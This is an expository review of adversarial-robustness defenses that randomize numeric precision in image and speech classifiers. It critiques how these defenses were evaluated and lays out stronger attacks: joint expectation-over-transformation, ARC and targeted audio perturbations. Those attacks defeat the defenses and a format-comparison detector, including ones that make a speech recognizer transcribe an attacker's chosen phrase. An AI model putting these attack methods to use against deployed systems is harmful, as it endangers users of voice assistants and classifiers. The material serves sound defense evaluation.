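These full-precision baselines were ordinary for 2021 and are now far from the best. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks CIFAR-10 defenses by accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reported about 74% on that test in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using a deterministic network. That is higher than any random-precision CIFAR-10 result in the table, even though those results were measured under PGD-20, which is usually a weaker attack. Their network was much larger and trained on far more data, so the difference is little evidence about random precision itself. But a gain over a 51% baseline may not carry over to a network that starts at 74%.

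### An attack that stopped too early

Most of the gain reported in *Double-Win Quant* disappears when PGD runs for all of its steps. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2022) evaluated the method with its official code in *Random Normalization Aggregation for Adversarial Defense*. They reported that the original evaluation used an attack that stopped perturbing an image as soon as the network misclassified it.

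Stopping an attack at the first misclassification doesn't weaken it against a fixed network, because an image that fools the network once will fool it again. But a random-precision network draws a new precision for the final prediction, so the same image may not fool it again. Suppose the correct class leads by 1.0 at 5 bits and by 1.3 at 9 bits, and each attack step reduces both leads by 0.3. After four steps the leads are −0.2 and 0.1. The attack stops because the 5-bit network is now wrong, but the 9-bit network still classifies the image correctly and would only have been fooled by a fifth step.

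The table shows percentage accuracy under PGD-20. The full-precision column comes from Fu and colleagues, whose smaller network is PreActResNet-18. Dong and colleagues trained the closely related ResNet-18.

| Dataset | Network | Full precision | Random precision, attack stops early | Random precision, all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 51.17 | 65.77 | 52.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-32 | 54.61 | 66.75 | 53.96 |
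| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 27.97 | 41.75 | 29.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-32 | 31.06 | 40.45 | 32.46 |

With all 20 steps, the difference from full precision ranges from −0.7 to +2.0 points, where the early-stopping attack gave 9 to 15.

Dong and colleagues were promoting a rival defense, so they had a reason to want this one to score low. But they used the original code and, for WideResNet-32, the original pretrained weights. Their early-stopping figures for WideResNet-32 match the published ones to two decimal places. Because the network is randomized, such a close match suggests that they copied these figures from the paper instead of measuring them again. The ResNet-18 figures differ slightly, so they probably were measured again, and they show the same 12- to 14-point drop. Nobody in this comparison retested the full-precision networks, but stopping early should hardly change their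 scores.

The early stop would also explain why a longer attack made so little difference, since extra steps cannot strengthen an example that the attack has already stopped changing. Going from 20 steps to 100 lowered the accuracy of Fu and colleagues' PreActResNet-18 only from 65.15% to 64.88%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was higher under the longer attack (42.10%) than under the shorter one (41.74%). The random draws alone could cause a difference of that size. When Dong and colleagues evaluated their randomized defense ten times, its accuracy varied between 59.15% and 60.72%.

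If Fu and colleagues used the same early-stopping attack for their transfer matrices, the attack partly explains the poor transfer between precisions, because examples that land just past the network's decision boundary at one precision would transfer badly even between high precisions.

### Random inference, random training and normalization

Random inference alone accounts for part of the reported gain, because the transfer matrices already showed an advantage for networks without random-precision training.

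The gaps between precisions are wider in the networks with random training, but those networks also have switchable batch normalization, which the others lack, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of random training. Separating the two effects would require training two more networks, one at random precision with a single set of batch normalization statistics, and one at a single precision with its statistics recalculated for each bit-width afterward.

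In their draft, Fu and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks with each of five sets of precisions (4–8, 4–12, 4–16, 8–12 and 8–16 bits), and every set beat full precision under PGD-20. They recommend a wide range because it lowers the chance that the attacker's precision matches the device's. But in the sets that start at 8 bits, rounding hardly differs between precisions, so the gain from these sets more likely comes from the separate normalization, the early-stopping attack, or both.

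Dong and colleagues' own defense, which draws at random among normalization layers instead of precisions, suggests that normalization matters. Under PGD-20 with all steps, it kept 59.79% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 60.49% with WideResNet-32, or 7.6 and 6.5 points more than random precision. It also uses a different form of adversarial training, so normalization may not explain the whole gain. These scores are also upper bounds, because an attack designed for random normalization could lower them.

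### Running at one precision afterward

Random-precision training could help a network that later runs at a single precision, since weights that work under many rounding errors might also be less sensitive to an attack. The results above do not show whether it does, because the baselines are all full-precision networks and the random-precision networks also switch precision at inference. In Fu and colleagues' list of contributions, "fixed-point precisions" refers to the integer number format, not to a precision that stays constant.

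Fu and colleagues let the device run at a constant 4 bits, but they suggest this for safe environments, where it saves energy but reduces robustness. A constant precision also lets the attacker match it every time, which is the least favorable case for the network in their matrices. Measuring the benefit of random-precision training would require running the randomly trained network at a constant 4 bits, attacking it at 4 bits, and comparing it with a network adversarially trained at 4 bits throughout.

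*2-in-1 Accelerator* tests only adversarial attacks, so it does not show whether random-precision training helps against sensor noise, blur or noisy hardware. It might help, because training with noise makes networks tolerate similar noise, but the benefit may be small. At 4 bits on a range from 0 to 1, a typical rounding error is about 0.02, but most of the precisions drawn during training are 8 bits or more and add almost no error. Blur or a flipped bit can also change a value by much more than rounding does.

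### Cycling through bit-widths to resist patches

Adversarial patches are a harder case for a network trained at a single precision. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* reports tests of patch-based adversarial training, in which the network trains on images that already contain adversarial patches. After this training, 8 × 8 pixel patches fooled a quantized network 40.56% of the time when they came from the configuration it had trained on, and 71.42% of the time when they came from a 4-bit network. For 10 × 10 pixel patches, the rate rose from 56.77% to 78.34% when the patches came from a 2-bit network. The mismatch in precision helped the attacker here because the network had learned to recognize only certain patches.

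During training, the paper's remedy, QADT-R (Quantization-Aware Defense Training with Randomization), generates patches on a network with simulated rounding, so that they resemble the patches a deployed quantized network would face. It also cycles through several bit-widths so that the weights do not adapt to a single one, and adds random perturbations to the gradient computation to make it harder for an attacker to optimize a patch.

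QADT-R is designed to make a network resist patches at whatever precision a device uses. Unlike Random Precision Switch, it does not depend on a random draw at inference. Its designers report that it lowers patch success rates by up to 25% compared with patch-based adversarial training and *Double-Win Quant*, and by over 40% for patch configurations not used in training, while clean accuracy drops by less than 2%.

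The perturbed gradients are a reason for caution because they could cause gradient masking. The paper's attacks on individual pixels also look weak. An adversarially trained full-precision network lost only 3.7 points under PGD-20 at a budget of 0.03, whereas Fu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 baseline lost about 31 at nearly the same budget. The patch results may be sounder, but attacks that do not use the defended network's gradients would make them more convincing.

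Guesmi and colleagues replaced this scheme in *TriQDef*. Training begins at high precision and gradually adds lower ones, all with the same weights, and each step adds up the loss over every precision active at that point. The loss also includes a penalty on each pair of precisions i and j:

penalty = 0.5 · (edge overlap of i and j) + 1.0 · (texture similarity of i and j)

One form of the penalty compares the activations inside the network, and another compares the input gradients. The penalty makes the network's versions differ so that an adversarial patch made for one fails on the others, whereas ordinary switchable networks need their versions to agree. The device then runs the network at a single precision, which adds no overhead at inference.

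Guesmi and colleagues report that attack success rates were more than 40% lower on combinations of patch and precision absent from training, while clean accuracy fell by about 2%. This result comes closer than Fu and colleagues' to testing whether training at many precisions helps a network that runs at one, but the penalties could account for the improvement. The penalties also target patches made at another precision, and an attacker who has the deployed network can make the patch at the precision it uses.

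### The cost in bits and hardware

Random precision takes less computation than full precision but more than a fixed low precision. The work of multiplying two b-bit numbers grows roughly as b², so an occasional 16-bit draw adds much more computation than a 4-bit draw saves. The table gives the average computation if every whole number of bits in the range is equally likely.

| Precisions | Average bits | Average b² | Cost relative to fixed 4-bit |
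|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 4-bit | 4 | 16 | 1.0 |
| 4 to 8 bits | 6 | 38 | 2.4 |
| Fixed 8-bit | 8 | 64 | 4.0 |
| 4 to 12 bits | 8 | 71 | 4.4 |
| 4 to 16 bits | 10 | 114 | 7.1 |
| Fixed 16-bit | 16 | 256 | 16.0 |

The default set therefore needs about seven times the multiplication work of a fixed 4-bit network and 1.8 times that of a fixed 8-bit one. The device must also store the weights at the highest precision. At 16 bits, they take four times the memory of 4-bit weights, no matter how often the device draws a low precision.

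The savings also depend on hardware that can change its precision. Fu and colleagues compare two existing designs. Stripes processes numbers one bit at a time, so it supports any precision but is slow at low precisions. Bit Fusion combines 2-bit multipliers and is faster, but it supports only 2, 4, 8 and 16 bits, so a 5-bit calculation takes as long as an 8-bit one. With the default set, rounding each draw up to the next precision Bit Fusion supports would raise the average b² from 114 to 178.

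Their own chip design combines small units that each process up to 4 bits over several cycles. A larger number a splits into a high part and a low part, a = a_H · 2^m + a_L, and the product of two such numbers is

a · b = a_H b_H · 2^(2m) + (a_H b_L + a_L b_H) · 2^m + a_L b_L

Multiplying by a power of 2 means shifting the bits, and the circuits that shift and add take up 67% of a Bit Fusion multiplication unit's area. Fu and colleagues first add the terms that need the same shift, across all the products that go into one output, and then shift each total once. For n products, this cuts the number of shifters between the small units from 4n to 4. Shifting and adding then take up 39.7% of the area, which leaves room for more multipliers.

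In Fu and colleagues' tests on six networks, the design processed 1.41 to 2.88 times as many inputs per second as Bit Fusion and 1.15 to 4.59 times as many as Stripes, with up to 7.58 times the energy efficiency of Bit Fusion. These figures come from a simulator they built from synthesized circuit designs, not from a manufactured chip. The comparisons are between different chips at equal precision, so they measure the benefit of the circuit, not of random precision. A fixed 4-bit network could run on the same chip with the same advantage over Bit Fusion, and it would avoid the extra computation of high-precision draws.

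On ResNet-50, the new design had 12.8 times the throughput per unit area of DNNGuard, a chip that runs a second network to detect adversarial inputs, when it chose among precisions of 4 to 8 bits. Widening the range to 4 to 16 bits, as Fu and colleagues recommend for robustness, halved that advantage to 6.4 times.

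## Attacks that take all the precisions into account

An attacker who doesn't know which precision a device will draw can still look for one perturbation that fools the network at many precisions. If such a perturbation exists for most of the images on which the network can be fooled at all, random precision adds little robustness, even if attacks made against one precision transfer poorly to others.

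### The lowest accuracy an attacker can reach

Let α_q be the probability that the device runs at precision q. For a given image, let c_q(δ) be 1 if the network at precision q classifies x + δ correctly, and 0 otherwise. An attacker who knows the weights and the probabilities has to solve

minimize over δ: Σ α_q · c_q(δ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The sum is the expected accuracy on that image. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) uses the same objective for a device that picks one of several networks at random. A network that switches precision is a special case of such a device.

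At each precision, the attacker's δ can do no more damage than the best perturbation for that precision alone. Averaging over all test images gives

A_random ≥ Σ α_q · A_q

where A_random is the robust accuracy of the random-precision network and A_q is the robust accuracy at a fixed precision q. The two sides are equal when every image has one perturbation that fools all the precisions that can be fooled on that image. The right side is an average, so it is never higher than the best A_q. Random precision can therefore beat the best fixed precision only if, on some images, the attacker has to choose which precisions to fool.

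Suppose a device runs at 4 or 8 bits with equal probability, and 100 test images divide as follows. The last two columns give the expected number of correct answers.

| Images | 4 bits | 8 bits | No perturbation fools both | One perturbation fools both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Safe | Safe | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | Safe | Can be fooled | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | Can be fooled | Safe | 5 | 5 |
| 40 | Can be fooled | Can be fooled | 20 | 0 |
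| All 100 | 50% robust | 50% robust | 70% | 50% |

Random precision adds 20 points in one case and nothing in the other, even though the robust accuracies at each precision are the same in both. The transfer matrix could also be the same.

Gains like the 20 points in this example are possible in theory. Pinot and colleagues (2020) used game theory to argue that a randomized classifier can be more robust than any deterministic one. Whether a particular network achieves such a gain depends on how often the same perturbation fools several of its precisions.

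Expected accuracy also applies only when the attacker gets one attempt. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly needs it to fool the network at only one precision, because the device will eventually draw that precision. Accuracy in the example is then 40% in both columns, which is worse than with either fixed precision.

### Expectation over transformation

Expected accuracy changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Attackers maximize the expected loss instead, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

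∇ Σ α_q · L(f_q(x + δ), y) = Σ α_q · ∇L(f_q(x + δ), y)

Averaging gradients over all the precisions is a form of expectation over transformation (EOT). *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes the general version, in which the attacker samples the model's random choices several times and averages the gradients. A random-precision network has only a few versions, so the attacker can compute the average exactly. With precisions from 4 to 16 bits, each step needs 13 gradients, so a 20-step attack needs 260 instead of 20.

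Some attacks average the network's outputs instead of its losses. This can go wrong when the network is far more confident at one precision than at the others. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.5 at 12 precisions and trails by 7 at the thirteenth. The average lead is about −0.08, so the averaged network is wrong, but the device still classifies the image correctly 12 times out of 13.

### Why the averaged gradient can miss

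Averaging the losses can fail too. Take a network with two classes that runs at 4 or 8 bits with equal probability, and suppose the correct class leads by 0.3 at both. The attacker can change two pixels by a and b, measured as fractions of the budget, so both lie between −1 and 1. The leads become

4 bits: 0.3 − 0.3a + 0.1b

8 bits: 0.3 + 0.1a − 0.3b

Raising either pixel lowers the average lead, so PGD on the average loss sets both a and b to 1. Both leads are then 0.1, so the attack fools neither version. With a = 1 and b = −1, the 4-bit lead would be −0.1, and the device would be wrong half the time.

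More steps or restarts would not help here, because PGD maximizes the average loss, and a higher average loss does not always mean lower accuracy. The average cross-entropy loss is 0.64 for the perturbation that fools neither version and 0.57 for the one that fools the 4-bit version.

Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that this can happen with linear classifiers. The averaged gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of all the models, so PGD in effect attacks a classifier that may not belong to the ensemble. They call an attack consistent if it always finds an adversarial perturbation when one exists and every model classifies the clean image correctly. PGD with averaged gradients is not consistent.

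Their alternative, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), goes through the models one at a time, starting with the one the device picks most often. For each model, it does the following:

1. Approximate the decision boundary near the current image by flat surfaces and find the nearest one. Under an L∞ budget, the distance is the lead over the other class divided by the sum of the absolute values of the lead's gradient.
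2. Add a push toward that surface. If the surface is within reach, make the push large enough to cross it despite the earlier pushes.
3. Keep the new perturbation only if the expected accuracy does not rise.

In the two-pixel example, the distance to the 4-bit boundary is 0.3/0.4, or 75% of the budget, so ARC crosses it and brings accuracy down to 50%. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC is consistent for linear classifiers, but the guarantee doesn't hold for deep networks, where ARC repeats the loop many times with small steps.

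They tested both attacks on pairs of CIFAR-10 networks built with boosted adversarial training, a method from Pinot and colleagues. The first network gets ordinary adversarial training, and the second trains only on adversarial examples made for the first. The device picks the first about 90% of the time. The table gives accuracy in percent at a budget of 8 brightness levels.

| Architecture | First network alone, PGD | Random pair, averaged PGD | Random pair, ARC |
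|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23 | 59.27 | 44.59 |
| VGG-16 | 49.02 | 57.82 | 42.93 |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73 | 61.61 | 47.43 |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88 | 63.86 | 48.65 |

Randomization gained 9 to 15 points when tested with averaged PGD but lost 3 to 6 when tested with ARC. The pattern was the same on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In every test with ARC, the device did best by always using the first network.

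The ARC results are close to the minimum that the inequality allows. If the second network has no robust accuracy, the minimum average for ResNet-20 is 0.9 × 45.66 = 41.1%, and ARC reduced the average to 40.71%. For the other four architectures, the calculated minimum is within 2 points of the measured value. The measured value can be slightly below this minimum because PGD gives only an upper bound on the first network's robust accuracy. One perturbation therefore seems to have fooled both networks on nearly every image where each could be fooled separately.

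Ten random restarts made averaged PGD slightly weaker. Accuracy on the ResNet-20 pair rose from 61.10% to 62.95%, even though restarts can only raise the loss that the attack reaches. The two-pixel example has the same mismatch between loss and accuracy.

Another of their tests looks more like random precision. They combined three ResNet-20 networks trained with DVERGE, a method that makes the members of an ensemble vulnerable to different perturbations. Each network was about 87% accurate on examples made for the other two and failed completely on examples made for itself. Attacking one network would therefore leave an average accuracy of about 58%. Averaged PGD reduced accuracy to 43.36%, and ARC reduced it to 14.88%, removing most of the protection that poor transfer between the networks seemed to offer.

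Versions of one network with shared weights may have much more similar gradients than separate networks do, so these results don't show that averaged PGD fails against random precision. Averaging works well when the gradients are similar. But random precision can protect a network only to the extent that its versions respond differently to a perturbation, and averaging becomes less reliable as those differences grow.

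ARC's order of attack also needs to change when every precision is equally likely, because sorting by probability then gives an arbitrary order. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proposes going through the models in random order instead.

### The defenders' own tests

Fu and colleagues tested Random Precision Switch with several attacks besides ordinary PGD. E-PGD runs PGD on the averaged output of all the candidate precisions, so it is the same as PGD for the full-precision network. CW-Inf is their variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack, and Bandits only queries the network. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent for PreActResNet-18 with PGD adversarial training.

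| Attack | Budget | Full precision | Random precision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 8 | 59.75 | 71.75 | 12.0 |
| Bandits | 12 | 46.04 | 70.52 | 24.5 |
| CW-Inf | 8 | 57.88 | 71.44 | 13.6 |
| CW-Inf | 12 | 46.70 | 65.57 | 18.9 |
| E-PGD, 20 steps | 8 | 51.17 | 60.14 | 9.0 |
| E-PGD, 100 steps | 8 | 50.93 | 60.08 | 9.2 |
| AutoAttack | 8 | 47.18 | 54.56 | 7.4 |
| AutoAttack | 12 | 27.59 | 35.83 | 8.2 |

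The gain shrinks as the attacks get stronger. It is 14 points under ordinary PGD, where the attacker picks one precision at random, 9 under E-PGD and 7.4 under AutoAttack. Fu and colleagues take the 9-point gain under E-PGD as evidence that the method withstands an attacker who knows the list of precisions. But AutoAttack left accuracy 5.6 points lower than E-PGD did, so E-PGD, which they designed for random precision, was not the strongest attack they ran. They also call AutoAttack adaptive, but it adapts its step size and was not designed for networks that switch precision.

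E-PGD also shows signs of having stopped early. Running it for five times as many steps lowered accuracy by only 0.06 points on CIFAR-10, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 37.58% to 37.89%. Dong and colleagues reported that the original evaluation of *Double-Win Quant* stopped changing an image at the first misclassification. If E-PGD does the same, it stops when the averaged output first becomes wrong, when about half of the precisions could still classify the image correctly.

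Part of AutoAttack's advantage over E-PGD could come from having more draws of the precision. AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if any of its four attacks succeeds, and a random-precision network may draw a new precision each time. An image that the network classifies correctly 90% of the time under each attack would then be classified correctly under all four only 66% of the time. Computing each example's accuracy at all 13 precisions would remove this uncertainty.

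The Bandits results are the least informative. When the budget rises from 8 to 12, accuracy falls by 13.7 points at full precision but only 1.2 points at random precision. At a budget of 12, accuracy is 35.83% under AutoAttack and 70.52% under Bandits, so Bandits fails to find successful perturbations for at least a third of the images. WideResNet-32 shows a similar gap, with 39.83% under AutoAttack and 67.01% under Bandits.

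The random choice of precision probably explains why Bandits fails. The attack estimates the gradient by comparing the network's loss on slightly different images, and if the precision changes between two queries, the comparison also includes the difference in rounding. Suppose a small step changes the loss by 0.001 and switching precision changes it by about 0.02. The attacker would have to average about 400 comparisons to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. An attacker who has the weights can avoid the problem by holding the precision fixed.

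Fu and colleagues argue that resistance to a gradient-free attack shows their defense does not rely on obfuscated gradients. But the failure of a black-box attack that the defense has disrupted is weak evidence either way. Their paper's headline gain in robust accuracy, "up to 24.48%", is the Bandits result at a budget of 12.

### Whether the attacker should pick at random

Fu and colleagues give two reasons for having the attacker draw a precision at random from the device's own set. First, a precision outside the set would weaken the attack. Second, if the attacker favored the most effective precisions, the device could respond by favoring the most robust ones.

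A small example shows how far the second reason holds. The table gives accuracy, in percent, under attacks made at 4 bits, at 8 bits, and at both precisions together.

| Attack made at | Device at 4 bits | Device at 8 bits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 40 | 55 | 47.5 |
| 8 bits | 60 | 50 | 55.0 |
| Both | 45 | 45 | 45.0 |

If the attacker and the device both choose 4 or 8 bits at random, accuracy averages 51.25%. An attacker who always uses 4 bits lowers it to 47.5%. If the device then runs at 4 bits only 20% of the time, accuracy is 52% against either attack. Fu and colleagues are therefore right that the device can recover the lost accuracy, and in this case gain a little, as long as the attacker has to choose a single precision.

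But the attacker can target both precisions at once. This attack leaves 45% accuracy whichever precision the device draws, so changing the probabilities cannot help. The device in the experiments draws every precision with equal probability, so the relevant figure for it is the lowest average in the table.

The other reason extrapolates from the transfer matrices, which only compare attacks made at one precision at a time. Yang and colleagues' substitute network, which alternates between two precisions, shows that an attack can do well without matching the device's precision, at least on networks without adversarial training.

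### Outside evaluations

Two papers from outside the original group give accuracy figures for *Double-Win Quant*. Dong and colleagues ran PGD for all 20 steps and found almost no gain over full precision. *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling* (Ma, Dong and Xu, 2023) lists 52.18% under PGD-20 and 49.70% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The two papers are not independent of each other, since Minjing Dong and Chang Xu worked on both.

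Ma and colleagues say that all the CIFAR-10 networks in their comparison are WideResNets, and they list plain adversarial training at 55.06% and 52.24% under the same two attacks. Random precision would then be worse than adversarial training alone. However, the 52.18% for random precision is exactly what Dong and colleagues had reported for a ResNet-18, so the comparison probably mixes two architectures. Ma and colleagues' ImageNet figures for the method, 42.88% and 42.72%, match those in *2-in-1 Accelerator*, so they probably copied those too.

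Ma and colleagues also report results for a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training, which is a fairer baseline. It scored 52.16% under PGD-20 and 47.69% under AutoAttack. If both random-precision figures come from a ResNet-18, random precision adds 0.02 points under PGD-20 and 2.0 under AutoAttack. Fu and colleagues reported gains of 14.0 and 7.4 points for a similar network.

Even these figures could be too high. Ma and colleagues' own defense, which draws some of the weights at random, kept 66.49% accuracy under FGSM, 69.48% under PGD-20 and 73.56% under AutoAttack with ResNet-18. FGSM takes a single step and should be the weakest attack, but it lowered accuracy the most, which suggests that the randomness disrupted the longer attacks. AutoAttack alone is therefore not a reliable test of a randomized network. Neither group reports testing random precision with ARC.

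### EMPIR and the vote across precisions

EMPIR, an earlier defense from Sen and colleagues, uses several precisions at once. Its three networks all vote on every image, so no network is chosen at random. In the CIFAR-10 version, one network has full precision, one has 4-bit weights and 2-bit activations, and one has 2 bits for both.

Sen and colleagues reported that EMPIR raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 15.2 points under four attacks with a large budget of 0.1. More than half of that gain came from a Carlini-Wagner attack with 50 iterations, where accuracy rose from 13.38% to 48.51%. Under PGD with 40 steps, it rose only from 10.69% to 13.55%.

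Their attacks used the average gradient of the networks that had voted for the winning class. When one network had been fooled but the other two outvoted it, this average excluded the fooled network, so later steps could make that network classify the input correctly again. This may have weakened the attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues examined EMPIR and twelve other published defenses, and broke or substantially weakened all thirteen. They first suspected gradient masking from the rounding, but the EMPIR code already approximated the gradient of the rounded layers. So they averaged the class probabilities of the three networks and ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss of the average. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031, less than a third of the budget Sen and colleagues had used.

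Tramèr and colleagues point out that this loss does not match the vote exactly. Suppose two networks give the correct class a probability of 0.45 and a wrong class 0.50, while the third gives them 0.98 and 0.01. The vote is already wrong, but the average still favors the correct class by 0.63 to 0.34, so the attack would keep changing an image that the vote already misclassifies. The attack succeeded anyway, so they saw no need for a better loss.

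When the vote is wrong, at most one of the three networks can be right, so if the device instead picked one of them at random, its accuracy on the same adversarial examples would be at most 1.5% + 98.5%/3, or about 34%. An attack aimed at the random draw would also target the third network and could lower accuracy further.

None of these three networks had adversarial training, so each probably had almost no robust accuracy on its own. EMPIR's failure shows that combining precisions does not make up for the lack of adversarial training. It is weaker evidence about Random Precision Switch, which starts with an adversarially trained network.

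### Random formats in speech recognition

In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) apply random precision to speech recognition. The device runs each prediction in FP32, FP16 or BF16, chosen at random. The method needs no retraining, and it needs no special chip because most graphics processors already support these formats. The network keeps the same weights and normalization at every precision, so this is a cleaner test of rounding than one that uses switchable batch normalization.

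Pizarro and colleagues tested four kinds of speech recognizer, including OpenAI's Whisper, on English recordings, and two of the four on German ones. They trained each in all three formats, 18 models in total. On ordinary speech, changing the format usually made almost no difference. One exception was an English encoder-decoder model (seq2seq) trained in FP16. When it ran in BF16, its word error rate on clear recordings rose from 2.92% to 5.75%, and the share of sentences with at least one error rose from 32% to 59%. They conclude that changing formats does not degrade accuracy, which is true of most of their models but not this one.

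In these targeted attacks, the attacker adds quiet noise to a recording so that the system transcribes a phrase the attacker chose. The main attack is a speech version of Carlini-Wagner with 4,000 iterations. The table shows the percentage of transcripts that differ from the attacker's phrase by at least one word, over 100 English recordings. Each attack used the format the model was trained in.

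| Model | Attack made in | Run in FP32 | Run in FP16 | Run in BF16 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | FP32 | 0 | 28 | 83 | 38.9 |
| CTC | BF16 | 70 | 67 | 0 | 44.8 |
| seq2seq | FP16 | 95 | 1 | 97 | 66.2 |
| Transformer | FP32 | 0 | 35 | 57 | 31.3 |
| Whisper | FP32 | 0 | 72 | 61 | 43.8 |
| Whisper | FP16 | 31 | 8 | 43 | 27.5 |

Changing the format clearly disrupts these attacks. For the CTC model, which uses a pretrained speech encoder, attacks made in FP32 transfer much better to FP16 than to BF16, whose grid is about eight times as coarse. This fits the idea that rounding protects the network, though the order is reversed for Whisper. The attack is also designed to find the quietest noise that works, so a small rounding difference can probably make it fail.

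These error rates compare the transcript with the attacker's phrase, not with the words the person spoke. A high rate means the attack missed its target, but the transcript may still be useless. With random formats, the CTC model attacked in FP32 had a word error rate of 10.93% relative to the target, so the attack nearly succeeded, and about nine words in ten were still the attacker's. If the target is "open the front door now" and the system transcribes "open the front door", the sentence counts as a failed attack.

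Even by the strict measure, many attacks succeed. Across the twelve English models, a device that chose its format at random still produced the attacker's exact phrase 34% to 73% of the time. Under a second attack, which shapes the noise to fall below the threshold of hearing, the range was 34% to 88%. The device picks the attacker's format a third of the time, so random choice could not have reduced these figures much below 33% even if attacks never transferred to the other formats.

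### Detecting attacks by comparing formats

Pizarro and colleagues also use the three formats to detect attacks. The system transcribes a recording in all three and computes the average word error rate between each pair of transcripts:

D(x) = (2 / (K(K − 1))) · Σ s(f_i(x), f_j(x)), summed over pairs i < j

Here K is the number of formats and s is the word error rate between two transcripts. If two formats give "open the door" and the third gives "open a door", the pairwise error rates are 0, 1/3 and 1/3, so D is 0.22. For ordinary speech, D is almost always near zero. The detector fits a normal distribution to the D values of ordinary recordings and flags any recording whose D is far outside it.

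The detector's AUROC is the probability that it scores an attacked recording higher than an ordinary one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Across both attacks, the detector reached 0.91 to 0.98 for the CTC and seq2seq models but only 0.75 to 0.86 for Transformer and Whisper. DistriBlock, an earlier detector that uses the model's uncertainty about each word or word fragment, did better on ten of the twelve models, but it needs the full output probabilities, while the new detector needs only the text. Comparing formats took 0.08 seconds per recording, while a detector that repeatedly adds random noise took 7.36 seconds.

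Neither the random choice of format nor the detector survived an attack on all three formats. Pizarro and colleagues changed the attack to minimize

‖δ‖ + c · (1/3) · Σ L(f_p(x + δ), target), summed over the three formats p

An attack that takes all the precisions into account computes expectation over transformation (EOT) exactly. The attacks ran for 1,000 iterations on German recordings with three CTC models, and every attack produced the attacker's exact phrase in every format. Because the three transcripts agreed, D was zero, and the detector's AUROC fell to 0.47 or 0.48, no better than guessing.

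The joint attacks needed only slightly louder noise than the ordinary ones. For the same three models, the signal-to-noise ratio dropped from 19.0–20.0 decibels under the ordinary attack to 17.4–18.8 under the joint one, which makes the noise roughly 12% to 31% stronger in amplitude. So every time, there was one perturbation that worked in all three formats, and it was close in size to one that worked in a single format. In the inequality above, the robust accuracy in each format was zero, and choosing the format at random added nothing.

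Averaging worked here because the attack was targeted. A loss is never negative, so if the average loss toward the target is close to zero, the loss in every format must be close to zero. An untargeted attack maximizes the average loss, and it can reach a high average by fooling the network by a wide margin in one format or by almost fooling it in all of them.

Combining the comparison of formats with DistriBlock made attacks harder. The version that forced attackers to add the most noise measures the model's uncertainty in each of the three formats. Attacks still evaded it (its AUROC was 0.47 to 0.53), but the signal-to-noise ratio fell to between −0.5 and 3.6 decibels, so the noise was almost as loud as the speech or slightly louder. Pizarro and colleagues point out that a person would easily hear such an attack, but voice assistants often run without anyone checking the audio.

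### What an adequate test would contain

A convincing test of random precision would begin by measuring robust accuracy at each fixed precision, using attacks made at that precision. The average of these values is the lowest accuracy a joint attack could reach. The highest value is the baseline that random precision has to beat, because a device could run at that precision all the time.

The test would then attack all the precisions together, in several ways:

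1. Run PGD on the average loss over every precision, with straight-through gradients and rescaled logits.
2. Run a targeted version for each wrong class, which minimizes the average loss toward that class. With 13 equally likely precisions, an average below 0.053 guarantees that all of them are fooled, since no single loss can then exceed 0.69, the loss at which the target has a probability of one half.
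3. Run ARC, going through the precisions in random order.
4. Include the examples made at each single precision, in case one of them does better than the joint attacks.

Each attack has to run until more steps stop making a difference. Tramèr and colleagues tested another ensemble defense, whose inventors had reported 48.4% accuracy under short attacks. Accuracy fell to 26% when they tripled the step size, 20% with 50 iterations, 10% with 250 iterations, and 7% with three repetitions. They then added an attack that starts from a heavily altered image and moves back toward the original, and after a few repetitions accuracy fell to 0%.

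For every image, the tester would run each candidate perturbation at all 13 precisions and keep the perturbation with the lowest expected accuracy. This takes 13 predictions per candidate, but the result doesn't depend on which precision is drawn at random, and the attack doesn't stop after fooling only one precision. On 10,000 test images, 100 steps of the joint attack take 13 million gradient computations, which is practical for networks as small as ResNet-18.

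Finally, the test would specify how many attempts the attacker gets. Suppose a perturbation fools 3 of the 13 precisions. The expected accuracy on that image is 77%, but an attacker who submits the image ten times has a 93% chance of fooling the network at least once. For a device that accepts repeated attempts, the test should also measure the share of images that the device classifies correctly at every precision under attack.

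## What can be proved about a quantized network

Accuracy under even the best known attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. A robustness certificate is a proof that no perturbation of a given input within a budget ε changes the predicted class. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have such a proof, is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy.

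Finding the worst perturbation exactly is NP-hard, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes. Some verifiers therefore compute a conservative approximation, which may fail to prove that a robust network is robust. Others, called complete verifiers, always end with a proof or a counterexample but need far more computation.

Many verifiers also treat the network as a function of real numbers and ignore rounding, so their certificates may not hold for the quantized version. Suppose a network picks the correct class whenever one hidden activation is above 0.3, and an attacker can lower that activation from 0.40 to 0.32 at most. At full precision, the network is robust on this input. The table shows the effect of rounding the activation.

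| Rounding step | 0.40 becomes | 0.32 becomes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
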